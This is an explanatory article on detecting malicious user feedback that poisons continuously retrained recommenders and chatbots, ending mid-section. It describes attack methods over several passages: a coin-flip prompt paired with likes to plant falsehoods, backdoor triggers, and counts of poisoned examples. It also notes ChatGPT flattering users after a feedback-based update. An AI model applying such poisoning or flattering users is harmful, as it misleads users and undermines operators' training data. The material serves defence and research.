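# Detecting poisoned user feedback in continuously retrained models

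## How user feedback trains a model, and how attackers poison it

Many online services retrain their machine-learning models on user feedback. A recommender, which picks the films, products or posts a person sees next, learns from ratings and clicks. A question-answering system, such as a chatbot, can learn from the like and dislike buttons beneath its answers. Almost anyone can open an account and try to change what the model learns by giving misleading feedback. Security researchers use the term "poisoning" for corrupting a model by influencing its training data. To defend against it, the operator can try to detect malicious feedback and exclude it before the next round of training.

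Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenager, is a famous but poorly documented case. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016). Within a day users had Tay posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, the Microsoft vice-president who wrote the company's apology, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted a critical oversight. He did not explain how the attack worked, as PCWorld noted in its report on the apology. Many people believed that users typed "repeat after me" followed by a phrase, which Tay both repeated and learned.

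A chatbot can repeat a sentence on request without any change to its model, but if it learns the sentence, it may offer it to strangers later. In its account, Microsoft didn't say what Tay stored, whether its model changed at all in those hours, or whether any filter screened the chats before they entered the training data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), counts Tay among the poisoning attacks already carried out in practice. That fits what Microsoft designed Tay to do, but it goes further than anything Microsoft disclosed. Better cases were scarce at least as of 2020, when Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, in *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, found almost no high-profile news stories about major poisoning incidents. Most of what researchers know about these attacks therefore comes from experiments.

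### One retraining cycle

Some operators retrain every hour and others every few months, but they follow the same steps. They serve the model, collect user feedback, filter it, retrain the model on what remains, and release the new version. Two invented examples are a film site that learns from star ratings and a city transport assistant that learns from likes and dislikes.

The current model first serves its users. The film site shows a viewer ten films, and the assistant answers a passenger who asks, "Does the 14 run on Sundays?" Some users then react. The viewer gives film 812 five stars, and the passenger presses the dislike button. The operator logs each reaction as a feedback record. The record's label is the judgment itself (the five stars or the dislike), and its target is what the user judged.

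Next the operator filters the records. The simplest filter checks only that each record is well formed, and Kirichenko and colleagues showed how little that achieves. They attacked a security system with the same cycle. For a day, 247 computers each counted which programs launched which others. A central server then merged the counts into one model of normal behaviour and sent it back to every computer. In one attack a single computer reported negative counts, which no uncompromised computer would do, so a format check would stop it. In another, one computer added 9,047 valid but misleading events to a total of more than 22 million, which lowered the suspicion rating of a rare event from 50 to 30. An average computer reported about 91,000 events a day, and the researchers judged that ordinary drift in the data could easily cause a change of that size. A film site collects different data but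 faces the same difficulty, because a format check cannot detect misleading records that are well formed.

Retraining comes fourth. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) write it as Θ* = arg min L(D), which means choosing the model settings Θ* that give the smallest error L on the collected data D. With a filter, the operator minimises the error on D′, the part of D that the filter lets through.

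One person's rating can change the ratings a model predicts for other people. Many recommenders describe each viewer and each film by a short list of numbers, and predict a rating by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results. Suppose account A has the numbers (1, 0.5) and film 812 has (2, 1), so the predicted rating is 2.5 stars. Account A then gives a false rating of five stars, making the error 2.5. One training step adds a tenth of the error times A's numbers to the film's numbers, which change from (2, 1) to (2.25, 1.125). The film's predicted rating rises from 3 to 3.375 for an honest viewer with the numbers (1, 1), but only from 1 to 1.125 for a viewer with (0, 1). The false rating has the most influence on people whose tastes resemble those of the account that gave it, which is one reason attackers give fake accounts a plausible history of ratings.

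The transport assistant learns from text. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) trained language models on votes using KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which needs only a like or a dislike for each answer. Let f be 1 for a like and −1 for a dislike. KTO divides the logged answer's probability under the model in training by its probability under a frozen reference model, and r is the logarithm of that ratio. The loss for one record is 1 − σ(fβ(r − z)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, β sets how strongly the loss responds to r − z, and z corrects for how far the model has drifted from the reference overall. After a like, the loss falls as r rises, so training makes the answer more probable. A dislike has the opposite effect, and the loss does not depend on whether the answer is true.

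The last step is release, when the new model replaces the old one, ideally after tests. Users then vote on its answers and lists in the next cycle. If poisoned feedback got through, honest users may now see the false answer, and some of them will like it.

Commercial chatbots use such votes. OpenAI's 2025 post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* describes an April update to ChatGPT that added a reward signal (a score that training tries to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The updated model flattered its users. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause this. It added that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, a passage Willison (2025) highlighted. OpenAI's explanation involves no attacker, and the votes were one suspected cause among several. Still, dishonest votes deserve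 some attention if honest ones can help push a widely used model in a direction its makers did not want. OpenAI also looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts when it tests candidate models on a small number of users before release, so this kind of vote can influence both training and pre-release testing.

### Poisoning, evasion, and what attackers want

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), distinguishes evasion from poisoning. In an evasion attack, someone alters the input to a finished model but not the model itself, for instance by marking a stop sign so that a vision system reads it as a speed limit. Once the sign is cleaned, the system reads it correctly again. Poisoning lasts longer because it changes the model. Kirichenko and colleagues consider it the most serious class of attack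 because the flaw affects every user and the operator can repair it only by retraining on clean data.

A single conversation can both fool a finished model and poison a later one. When a user coaxes a chatbot into a false statement, nobody else is affected at first. If the user then presses "like" and the operator trains on that like, the conversation becomes a poisoning attack. A feedback filter therefore has a narrower job than a conversation filter, because it can ignore strange prompts as long as no label from them reaches the training data.

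Attackers differ in how much of the system they want to damage, and some want to degrade all of it. *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* (2023) describes such an attack on a search engine that learns from clicks. The attacker clicks on irrelevant documents, so that training rewards bad results. The paper's simulated honest users include an "informational" type, who clicks on many documents without any particular preference. A detector that treats noisy clicks as malicious will discard these users' clicks too. Wang and colleagues suggest that a platform's competitors are often behind attacks meant to degrade the whole system.

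Other attackers have a single target. A push attack on a recommender is meant to raise the standing of one item, and a nuke attack is meant to lower it. Wang and colleagues write that sellers are the typical culprits. The equivalent attack on the transport assistant would make it give one false answer about one bus. Cinà and colleagues distinguish a further type, the backdoor, in which the model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Such a model can pass ordinary tests because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

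To catch push and nuke attacks, an operator has to count feedback separately for each target. Suppose the film site collects a million records in a cycle, and film 812 receives 60 honest ratings and 40 false ones from a seller. The false ratings make up 40 per cent of the film's ratings but only 0.004 per cent of all records, a share too small for any overall average to reveal.

### What an ordinary user controls

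The attacker is an ordinary user with no access to the operator's computers. On the film site, the attacker chooses which films to rate, what ratings to give and when to give them. On the transport assistant, the attacker also writes the question. With enough patience or money, the attacker can do this from many accounts. The operator controls the filter, the training method, the date of retraining and the weight of each vote. Wang and colleagues add that attackers usually know little about the model, have a limited budget and must avoid notice. To plan ahead, an attacker has to predict how training on the false data will change the operator's model, and may have to practise on a substitute model.

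Attackers can poison a question-answering model even when users can only vote on the answers it writes, a restriction many people took for a safeguard. Hillel and colleagues did this with a prompt that told the model to flip a coin and to give a true statement on one outcome and a false statement on the other. The attacker liked the false statement whenever it came up and disliked the true one. The attacker could also append the real question, "What is a wag?" (the wag is a fictional animal), so that training would tie the false answer to that question and not only to the coin game.

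The coin is meant to keep the probability of the false answer near one half, where training can still raise it substantially. If the model never gave the false answer, the attacker would have nothing to like, and if it always did, a like could not raise the probability any further.

To find out the most that votes could teach a model, the researchers first wrote the false records directly into the training data, which no user can do. Those records made up a tenth of a set of 2,000. After training, the model, Zephyr-7B-beta, chose the falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice trials and stated it in 93 per cent of answers to open questions. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. The researchers then used only prompts and votes, and report that a few hundred such interactions could still plant false claims. The experiments show that votes can change more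 than a model's tone, but they do not settle what the attack would achieve against a large commercial service, because Zephyr is a small model and no operator filtered the votes.

Some attackers poison feedback without voting. *The Like Trap* (2026) describes an attack on a recommender in which the attacker publishes posts and relies on the victims, who were AI agents in these experiments, to like them. The posts came in five stages. Posts from the first two stages collected many likes in the first 100 rounds. Posts from the last stage appeared mainly after round 100, when the victims' likes had already shifted the recommender towards them. Because the likes were sincere and came from real accounts, a search for dishonest voters would presumably find nothing wrong, and the operator would have to inspect the posts instead.

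### What a feedback record needs to contain

Training uses only a few fields from each feedback record. Hillel and colleagues trained on just the prompt, the response and the label. Detecting poisoned feedback requires more fields, and an operator who discovers an attack can't go back and log the ones that are missing. Two invented records show the fields that later checks depend on.

| Field | Film site | Transport assistant | Use in detection |
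|---|---|---|---|
| Account | A | B | Links records from one source |
| Time | 3 March, 14:02 | 3 March, 14:05 | Shows bursts and slow changes |
| Target | Film 812 | Sunday service, bus 14 | Lets the operator compare votes on the same matter |
| Response shown | Row of ten films, 812 in fourth place | "Yes, every 30 minutes" | Gives the label its meaning |
| Model version | 57 | 21 | Separates votes on old and new behaviour |
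| Label | Five stars | Dislike | The judgment that training will use |
| How the user came to see it | Home page | Typed the question | Explains honest surges, exposes odd routes |

The transport assistant should keep the full text of the question as well, because the target is only the operator's interpretation of it.

The response and version fields matter most when the model's output changes. If version 20 of the assistant said that bus 14 does not run on Sundays and version 21 says that it does, the same well-informed passenger may have liked the first answer in February and disliked the second in March. Without those fields, the two ratings seem to contradict each other.

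The last field, which records how users reached the film, is easy to neglect. When the film site puts film 812 on its home page, ratings will jump for innocent reasons. It is more suspicious if forty accounts all reached the film through a direct link when most viewers arrive from the home page, though a newsletter could produce the same pattern.

Account histories are personal data, and an operator may have good reasons to delete them after a few weeks. But deleting them makes it harder to detect a slow attack, in which the attacker spreads poisoned feedback over time so that no single period looks unusual.

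### Grouping questions into targets

A recommender gets its targets almost for free, since every film has an identifier. People who type questions supply no identifier, and they seldom phrase the same question in the same way. Here are four invented records from the transport assistant:

| Question | Answer shown | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Does the 14 run on Sundays? | No | Like |
| Is there a number 14 bus on Sunday? | Yes, every 30 minutes | Dislike |
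| 14 bus sunday?? | Yes, every 30 minutes | Like |
| Does the 14 run on Easter Sunday? | No | Like |

If the operator treats each wording as its own target, every target has one vote and there are no other votes to compare it with. The first three wordings belong together. A common way to detect this automatically is to turn each question into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The operator then measures the cosine similarity of two lists a and b, which is a·b / (|a||b|) and equals 1 when they point in the same direction, and groups questions whose similarity exceeds a threshold.

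A threshold alone is not enough, as the fourth question shows. Its wording is very close to that of the first, perhaps closer than "14 bus sunday??" is, but the right answer may differ because many bus companies run a special timetable at Easter. An operator can add rules that separate questions that differ in a date, a number or a "not", and check a sample of groups by hand.

Grouping prompts too broadly mixes questions with different answers, so honest users appear to contradict each other and the operator discards good feedback. Grouping them too narrowly helps the attacker, who can rephrase one question forty ways and leave a single vote in each of forty groups. The coin prompt from Hillel and colleagues is also hard to group. Most of its text is about the coin, so an embedding of the whole prompt may land far from the prompts that simply ask about the bus. The operator would do better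 to extract the question from the prompt before grouping it.

After grouping, the operator should count the votes for each claim, because a vote on an answer is only indirectly a vote on the facts. The first three records contain two likes and one dislike, but that tally alone doesn't show which claim the votes support. When read with the answers, the first two records support the claim that the bus does not run on Sundays, and the third supports the claim that it does.

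### The filter and its five signals

*Detecting and delaying effect of machine learning model attacks*, a patent held by Kesarwani, Kumar and colleagues (US10824721B2), describes a deployed model that receives input from its users. Before retraining, the system applies "a malicious input detection technique", removes whatever the technique identifies as malicious, and retrains on the remainder. The abstract does not specify a particular technique. Because the filter runs before training, the operator can restore a record that was discarded by mistake, whereas removing the effect of a bad record from a trained model generally means training again.

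It also promises only to delay the effect of malicious input, without explaining why. One plausible reason is that the false ratings a filter misses can accumulate. Suppose that 40 false ratings are enough to push film 812 up the list, and that the filter catches nine in ten. An attacker who submits 40 gets four through. If the operator keeps old ratings in the training data and the attacker submits another 40 every cycle, the fortieth false rating gets through in the tenth cycle. The filter has then delayed the attack by nine cycles, during which somebody might notice it.

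What the patent's abstract leaves open is how to tell a malicious record from an honest one. An operator can look for five signals, and each amounts to a question about the log:

- Unusual inputs: does this question, or this pattern of ratings, resemble what users normally send?
- Contradictory labels: does the label conflict with other evidence about the same target, such as earlier votes or facts that the operator has verified?
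- Timing: has the feedback on this target changed suddenly, or drifted steadily in one direction, without an ordinary cause?
- Individual accounts: does the whole history of this account look like that of someone using the service for its own sake?
- Accounts acting together: do several accounts choose the same targets, labels and times more often than independent people would?

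## How much malicious feedback does harm, and how accurate a detector must be

The accuracy a filter needs depends on how much poisoned feedback the model can tolerate, and experimental results on that vary widely. One simulated question-answering system kept improving while a tenth of its users voted dishonestly. In another experiment, a hundred false records among ten thousand ordinary ones were enough to make a model prefer false statements to true ones. These results are compatible because the simulation spread dishonest votes across all of the system's knowledge, while the hundred false records concentrated on a few claims.

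### A museum guide with dishonest visitors

The simulation comes from Galinkin's *Catch Them If You Can*, a master's thesis from about 2017. The thesis is about SQALPEL, a system that IBM, the Mauritshuis museum in The Hague and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam built to answer visitors' questions about a Rembrandt painting. SQALPEL picks one stored answer for each question, and the visitor presses like or dislike. The app was not ready for the public, so Galinkin simulated the visitors.

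On each simulated day, 200 visitors asked about ten questions each. Honest visitors' votes agreed with the truth 82 per cent of the time, a rate taken from a study of how often ordinary people and experts agree when judging documents. Malicious visitors voted against the truth at the same rate. The system retrained on the votes every night, and Galinkin then measured the percentage of test questions it answered correctly.

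With 10 per cent of visitors malicious, the system improved almost linearly over two weeks. At 20 to 30 per cent, it stagnated. When Galinkin extended those runs to 26 days, performance rose slightly overall but fell slightly on questions that no simulated visitor had asked. Above 30 per cent, performance fell quickly, and could fall more in a single day than it rose in 14 days without malicious visitors. At 60 per cent, the number of correct answers halved in two weeks.

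The decline began well below a malicious share of one half because the system dropped a question and its answer from training once dislikes outnumbered likes, and often only a few votes decided this. If m is the malicious share, a vote agrees with the truth with probability 0.82(1 − m) + 0.18m, or 0.82 − 0.64m. At a malicious share of 30 per cent, 63 per cent of votes are still right, but a correct answer with few votes can still get more dislikes than likes. About four-fifths of the votes concerned questions based on interviews with museum visitors, and the rest questions based on books about the painting. Galinkin's settings imply roughly 13 votes for each interview question over two weeks, but only three or four for each book question. The table gives the chance that a correct answer gets more dislikes than likes, assuming independent votes.

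| Malicious share | Votes that agree with the truth | Correct answer rejected after 3 votes | Correct answer rejected after 13 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 76% | 15% | 2% |
| 20% | 69% | 23% | 7% |
| 30% | 63% | 31% | 17% |
| 60% | 44% | 60% | 68% |

The real losses were probably higher, because the system retrained every night and one early dislike could remove a correct answer. Galinkin expected that a rejected answer would never return to the training data. Still, the arithmetic fits an odd result in the thesis: performance on the book questions fell in every experiment. When votes are scarce, honest mistakes alone can do damage, and a few malicious votes add a lot to it.

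Galinkin thought a museum was more likely to face one bad day, such as a visit from a badly behaved group, than a constant stream of saboteurs. To test that case, the simulation held the malicious share of visitors at 10 per cent and raised it to 60 per cent for a single day. Performance dropped by 7 per cent when this was the opening day, 2.7 per cent when it was day 3 and 1.4 per cent when it was day 12. Later bad days did less harm because honest votes had already built up. For example, an answer with eight likes and two dislikes survives five new dislikes, but a single dislike is enough to eliminate an answer with no votes.

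Galinkin concluded from this that an operator can ignore a sudden peak after the first few weeks. That seems too optimistic, because both systems that had a bad day were still behind the undisturbed one when the simulation ended. The thesis also set aside attacks on a single question because they would spoil only one answer, but that may be the answer the attacker wants to spoil. The measurements were rough too, since the program that marked the system's answers disagreed with hand labels in 112 of 784 cases. The range of 20 to 30 per cent therefore describes one system under one kind of attack, and an operator shouldn't treat it as a safety limit.

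### Attacks that concentrate on a few claims

Hillel and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which an attacker uses only prompts and votes to promote a few false claims. To find out how many votes this attack needs, they used false financial news, such as a report of a sudden fall in share prices. They then showed the trained model a true and a false statement and recorded how often it chose the false one.

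The seven-billion-parameter model chose the false statement 34 per cent of the time before the attack, and about 81 per cent of the time after training on 2,000 records, 200 of them poisoned. The effect was already statistically significant with 100 poisoned records. When the researchers mixed the poisoned records with 10,000 ordinary ones, so that about 1 per cent were malicious, the model still chose the false statement 73 per cent of the time. That is a tenth of the malicious share at which Galinkin's system still improved. The attack also worked on claims about an invented animal, for which the model chose the false statement 5 per cent of the time before the attack and as much as 65 per cent after it.

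But chatbot users seldom choose between two prepared statements, and when Hillel and colleagues asked open questions instead, most of the effect disappeared. With training sets of up to 5,000 records, up to 40 per cent of them poisoned, the model still answered questions about the invented animals and the financial news much as it had before the attack. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned records out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16 per cent of the time. So the 73 per cent figure is evidence that a small number of votes can change a model's preferences, but much weaker evidence that they can change what ordinary users read.

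The exception was computer code. With only 200 poisoned records out of 2,000, the model wrote a particular security flaw into 60 per cent of its solutions to open tasks. The researchers suggest that it is easier to push a model towards something it can already do than to make it assert a new falsehood. If they are right, an operator should worry more about feedback that rewards bad behaviour the model is already capable of than about feedback that rewards invented facts.

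The training method also seems to matter. The figures above come from KTO. Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal attack with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They report poisoned choices in 11 per cent of the two-statement tests and poisoned answers to 5 per cent of open questions. They call these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11 per cent is well below the 65 per cent under KTO. They also tested only a limited set of claims.

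### Why a count can matter more than a share

Diluting the poison did so little because training adds up the small changes from each record. Suppose an operator trains once through N records in batches of B. Training makes N/B updates, each averaged over its batch, so a single record moves the model by roughly ηg/B, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and g is the record's push on the model. If M malicious records all push in the same direction, together they move the model by about Mηg/B, which doesn't depend on N. Extra records on other subjects therefore add more updates but don't weaken the effect of the malicious records.

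This is only an approximation, because each push shrinks as the model learns and later updates can partly undo earlier ones. It also assumes that the operator trains on every record. If the operator trains on a random sample instead, the malicious share of the feedback matters again. For example, if the operator draws 10,000 records from a million, an attacker with 100 malicious records can expect only one to enter the training set.

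Honest votes offset malicious votes on the same claim. If H honest records oppose the M malicious ones with equal force, the model moves in proportion to M − H. Hillel and colleagues mixed their poisoned feedback with a general collection of feedback, and they suspect that the general feedback failed to cancel the attack because it was largely unrelated to the false claims. In Galinkin's simulation, by contrast, honest and malicious visitors voted on the same answers, so the outcome depended on which side had more votes. This is another reason to count votes separately for each target.

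Evidence from other stages of training supports this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this and 100 were too few, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

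Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. In one experiment, the backdoor made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the attack's success rate above 80 per cent, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. On the curve they fitted to these results, an attack on a training set a hundred times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples. They warn that slightly different data could have produced a different curve.

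A backdoor is an easy case for the attacker because hardly any honest examples contain the trigger, so hardly any counteract it. Adding examples that did counteract it worked well. When the researchers trained the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo further on about 100 German questions with English answers, the attack's success rate fell below 30 per cent. In a separate experiment with another model, training on many ordinary clean examples after the poisoned ones eventually reduced the success rate almost to zero. This is encouraging for operators who retrain often, provided that the attacker stops and the operator drops old votes from the training data.

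These counts are not fixed. Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned examples at their highest learning rate and 90 at their lowest. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) trained models more gently still, and neither 50 nor 100 poisoned examples produced a successful attack in nine attempts each. But in *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples in a training set of about a thousand gave an average success rate of 39 per cent on one writing task, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original. In all three papers the attacker supplied whole training examples, which a voter cannot do.

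Some researchers have found that the share of poisoned examples matters. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, hid a favourable attitude towards a chosen subject in innocent-looking training text, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, when a model is trained on a fixed collection of preferences, an attacker may have to add a large set of poisoned ones to mislead it.

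In special circumstances, clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers from another model that had been instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list came from a user called Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael. Their explanation is that the model learned from the contrast with the clean lists that Michael was what distinguished the poisoned ones. They also found that the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data.

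An operator testing suspicious feedback should mix it with ordinary feedback, because training on the suspicious records alone could make them look harmless. The safest way to learn how many false votes a system can receive without harm is to train test copies of it with known numbers of false votes, including some votes that all concern one target.

### Measuring a detector

A detector usually gives each feedback record a suspicion score, and the operator flags every record whose score exceeds a threshold. Four measures describe how well this works:

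- Recall is the share of malicious records that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of honest records that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged records that are malicious.
- ROC-AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random malicious record a higher score than a random honest one. A detector that guesses has a ROC-AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of records that are malicious, because it is calculated from both malicious and legitimate records. Recall is calculated from malicious records alone, and the false-positive rate from legitimate records alone. If π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, precision is πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

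Suppose a large service receives a million votes a day, of which 5,000 (0.5 per cent) are malicious. A detector with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent would flag 4,500 of the malicious votes, but it would also flag 19,900 of the 995,000 honest ones. The table compares this detector with one whose false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent.

| | False-positive rate 2% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
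|---|---|---|
| Malicious votes flagged | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Malicious votes missed | 500 | 500 |
| Honest votes flagged | 19,900 | 995 |
| Precision | 18% | 82% |
| Malicious share of the remaining votes | 0.05% | 0.05% |

At the higher false-positive rate, more than four out of five flagged votes are honest. For even half of the flags to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.45 per cent. At the higher rate, the detector would still have a precision of 98 per cent on a sample with equal numbers of malicious and honest votes. Researchers often test on samples in which attacks are much more common than they would be in service, so an operator should recalculate any published precision with a realistic malicious share. That share may be very small, since in some attacks on recommenders fake profiles make up only 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of all profiles.

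ROC-AUC doesn't change with the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. For example, if two malicious records score 0.9 and 0.4 and three honest ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one malicious and one honest record. The malicious record scores higher in five of them, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still be useless. Suppose it gives its highest scores to 1 per cent of honest votes, perhaps those of users with unusual habits, and ranks every malicious vote just below them. Its ROC-AUC is 0.99. But if the operator can accept losing only 0.1 per cent of honest votes, the threshold has to lie among the scores of that 1 per cent, and the detector flags no malicious votes. An operator therefore learns more from the recall at a false-positive rate that the service can accept. Choosing that rate is harder when several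 signals each supply a score.

### Which errors do the most harm

In the last row of the table, the two detectors leave the training data almost equally clean despite their very different precision, because both miss the same 500 malicious votes. Recall largely determines how many malicious votes get through. The drawback of false positives is that honest votes are removed too.

The harm done by false flags depends partly on how the operator handles flagged votes. If the operator leaves them out of training, the detector with a precision of 18 per cent wastes 2 per cent of the honest feedback, which may make little difference to a large service. If employees have to read every flagged vote, they face 24,400 a day instead of about 5,500. Galinkin considered daily review by experts infeasible even for a small museum. If the operator suspends flagged accounts, most of the people it punishes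 will be honest.

The harm from filtering also depends on which honest votes are removed. Galinkin warned that a filter based on majority opinion penalises users who judge difficult answers, so it removes more people than are malicious and slows the system's learning. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared answers that a model had revised with and without user feedback. The feedback helped the model fix specific problems much more often. Yet when a problem was fixed only because of the feedback, language models acting as judges often chose the worse answer. An operator who uses such a judge to flag suspect feedback could therefore discard the most useful corrections.

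In a broad attack, these false positives often do more harm than missed malicious votes. Suppose that 30 per cent of all votes are malicious, enough to stall Galinkin's system. A mild filter with a recall of 60 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent reduces the malicious share to 15 per cent. A harsh filter with a recall of 90 per cent reduces it to 8 per cent but also discards half of the honest votes. Without a filter, a correct answer in the museum system that has received 14 votes has a 10 per cent chance of ending up with more dislikes than likes. The mild filter leaves about 11 votes and lowers the chance to 5 per cent. The harsh filter leaves about five votes and lowers it only to 8 per cent, because too few votes remain to outweigh honest mistakes.

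When an attacker has a single target, missed votes matter most, and the overall recall can hide them. On the service with 5,000 malicious votes a day, a detector with 90 per cent recall misses 500. If those include all 40 false ratings for film 812, recall on that film is zero and the attack has succeeded. Operators should therefore test a detector on small, concentrated attacks and calculate recall separately for each one.

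False positives on the same target come next, because the honest votes there counteract the attacker's. Film 812 has 60 honest ratings and 40 false ones. A filter that removes 36 of the false ratings and six of the honest ones reduces the malicious share to 7 per cent. A filter that removes 20 false and 30 honest ratings leaves the share unchanged at 40 per cent, yet those 30 lost ratings add only 0.003 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate of a service with a million votes a day. If the film had only ten honest ratings, the false ones would be the majority, and a filter that used the majority as its standard would begin to remove the honest ones.

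## Flagging unusual inputs

An operator can examine an input before looking at anyone's vote. The coin-flipping prompt that Hillel and colleagues used to plant false claims looks nothing like a passenger's question about a bus. An outlier detector measures such differences by comparing each new input with a trusted set, data that the operator has verified and ordinary users cannot alter. It flags inputs that lie too far from that set.

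### Measuring how unusual an input is

The detector first turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers. For a question, this is usually an embedding, the same kind of list that the operator uses to group questions into targets. Embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the transport assistant records each question's length, in tens of words, and counts travel words such as "bus" or "timetable". Longer questions tend to contain more travel words, and five trusted questions have the vectors (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5).

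Two new inputs arrive. One is a coin prompt of 40 words with a single travel word, so its vector is (4, 1). The other comes from an honest passenger who describes a complicated journey in 80 words, eight of them travel words, which gives (8, 8). The detector can score a new vector x in several ways:

- **Distance from the centre.** The centre c is the average of the trusted vectors, here (3, 3), and the score is |x − c|.
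- **Distance from the nearest neighbours.** The score is the distance from x to the k-th closest trusted vector. This example uses k = 1.
- **Error after compression.** Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which the trusted vectors vary most. The detector describes x using only those directions and measures what this leaves out. If the columns of V are the directions, the score is |(I − VVᵀ)(x − c)|, where I is the identity matrix. Here the only direction kept is the diagonal line through the five trusted questions.

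| Score | Highest among trusted questions | Coin prompt | Long journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | 2.8 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| Distance from the nearest neighbour | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Error after compression | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |

If the operator flags every score above the highest trusted one, the centre test flags the honest passenger but misses the coin prompt. It misses the coin prompt because the trusted questions form a long, thin line, and a circle that contains them all also contains the empty space where the coin prompt lies. The nearest-neighbour test flags both inputs. The compression test flags only the coin prompt, because it detects unusual combinations but not inputs that are extreme in an ordinary direction. The tests also disagree on real data, which are never this tidy, so an operator should try several of them.

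The film site can also turn an account's whole voting history into a vector, but checking that vector tests the account more than any one feedback record.

### What the cut-off costs

Operators usually choose a percentile of the trusted scores as the cut-off, such as the 95th, and set aside any new input that scores above it. They seldom use the highest trusted score, because one odd trusted question could then let almost anything through.

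Even when nobody is attacking, this cut-off will flag 5 per cent of honest users' records in every cycle if those users keep behaving as they did when the operator built the trusted set. On the service with a million votes a day, 5,000 of them malicious, it would flag 49,750 honest votes. Even if it caught every malicious vote, its precision would be only 9 per cent. A cut-off at the 99th percentile reduces the number of honest votes flagged to 9,950, but lets through more malicious inputs that are only slightly unusual.

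Some newer filters are designed to avoid discarding a fixed amount of data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for collections of images and captions that adapts how much it removes without knowing the malicious share. In tests on 19 attack configurations, it kept substantially more clean data than some competing filters. The paper still lists false positives on entirely clean collections as an important limit.

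The detector can also discard more honest feedback on some subjects than on others. Suppose passengers ask the transport assistant 98,000 questions a month about ordinary buses and 2,000 about a night ferry. The trusted set contains few ferry questions, so most ferry questions lie far from it. A detector that flags 4 per cent of the bus questions and 54 per cent of the ferry questions flags 5 per cent overall. The operator sees the expected rate, while the assistant loses more than half of its feedback about the ferry. Questions in a regional dialect can be flagged too often for the same reason, and when a new tram line opens, every early question about it may look unusual. The assistant also has the fewest honest votes on these kinds of questions to offset false ones.

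Separate cut-offs for each topic or language would spread the loss more evenly, but they require enough trusted examples in each group. With only 20 trusted ferry questions, the 95th percentile depends on the one or two strangest. The operator should keep flagged records instead of deleting them, so it can rescore them when the trusted set has grown.

### Building a trusted set

The obvious way to build a trusted set is to have staff read a random sample of real inputs. Questions written by staff are safer but less useful, because staff write more carefully than real users do. The operator can then add examples of rare topics and languages to the sample.

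Reading the random sample matters because it contains attacks too. If 1 per cent of inputs are malicious, a sample of 500 will contain about five. If staff miss one, a nearest-neighbour test with k = 1 will accept anything close to it. With k = 5, a new input needs five trusted examples nearby, so one missed attack does much less damage. However, a genuine topic with only four trusted examples will also look unusual.

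The operator should choose the cut-off using trusted examples that the detector does not store as neighbours. Otherwise each example may be its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero, and the cut-off will be too low.

### How well outlier detection works

An early test gave encouraging results. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues assumed that an operator can check only a small part of its training data. They used the checked examples as trusted data and built a separate detector for each label, so the spam detector compared emails marked as spam only with trusted spam.

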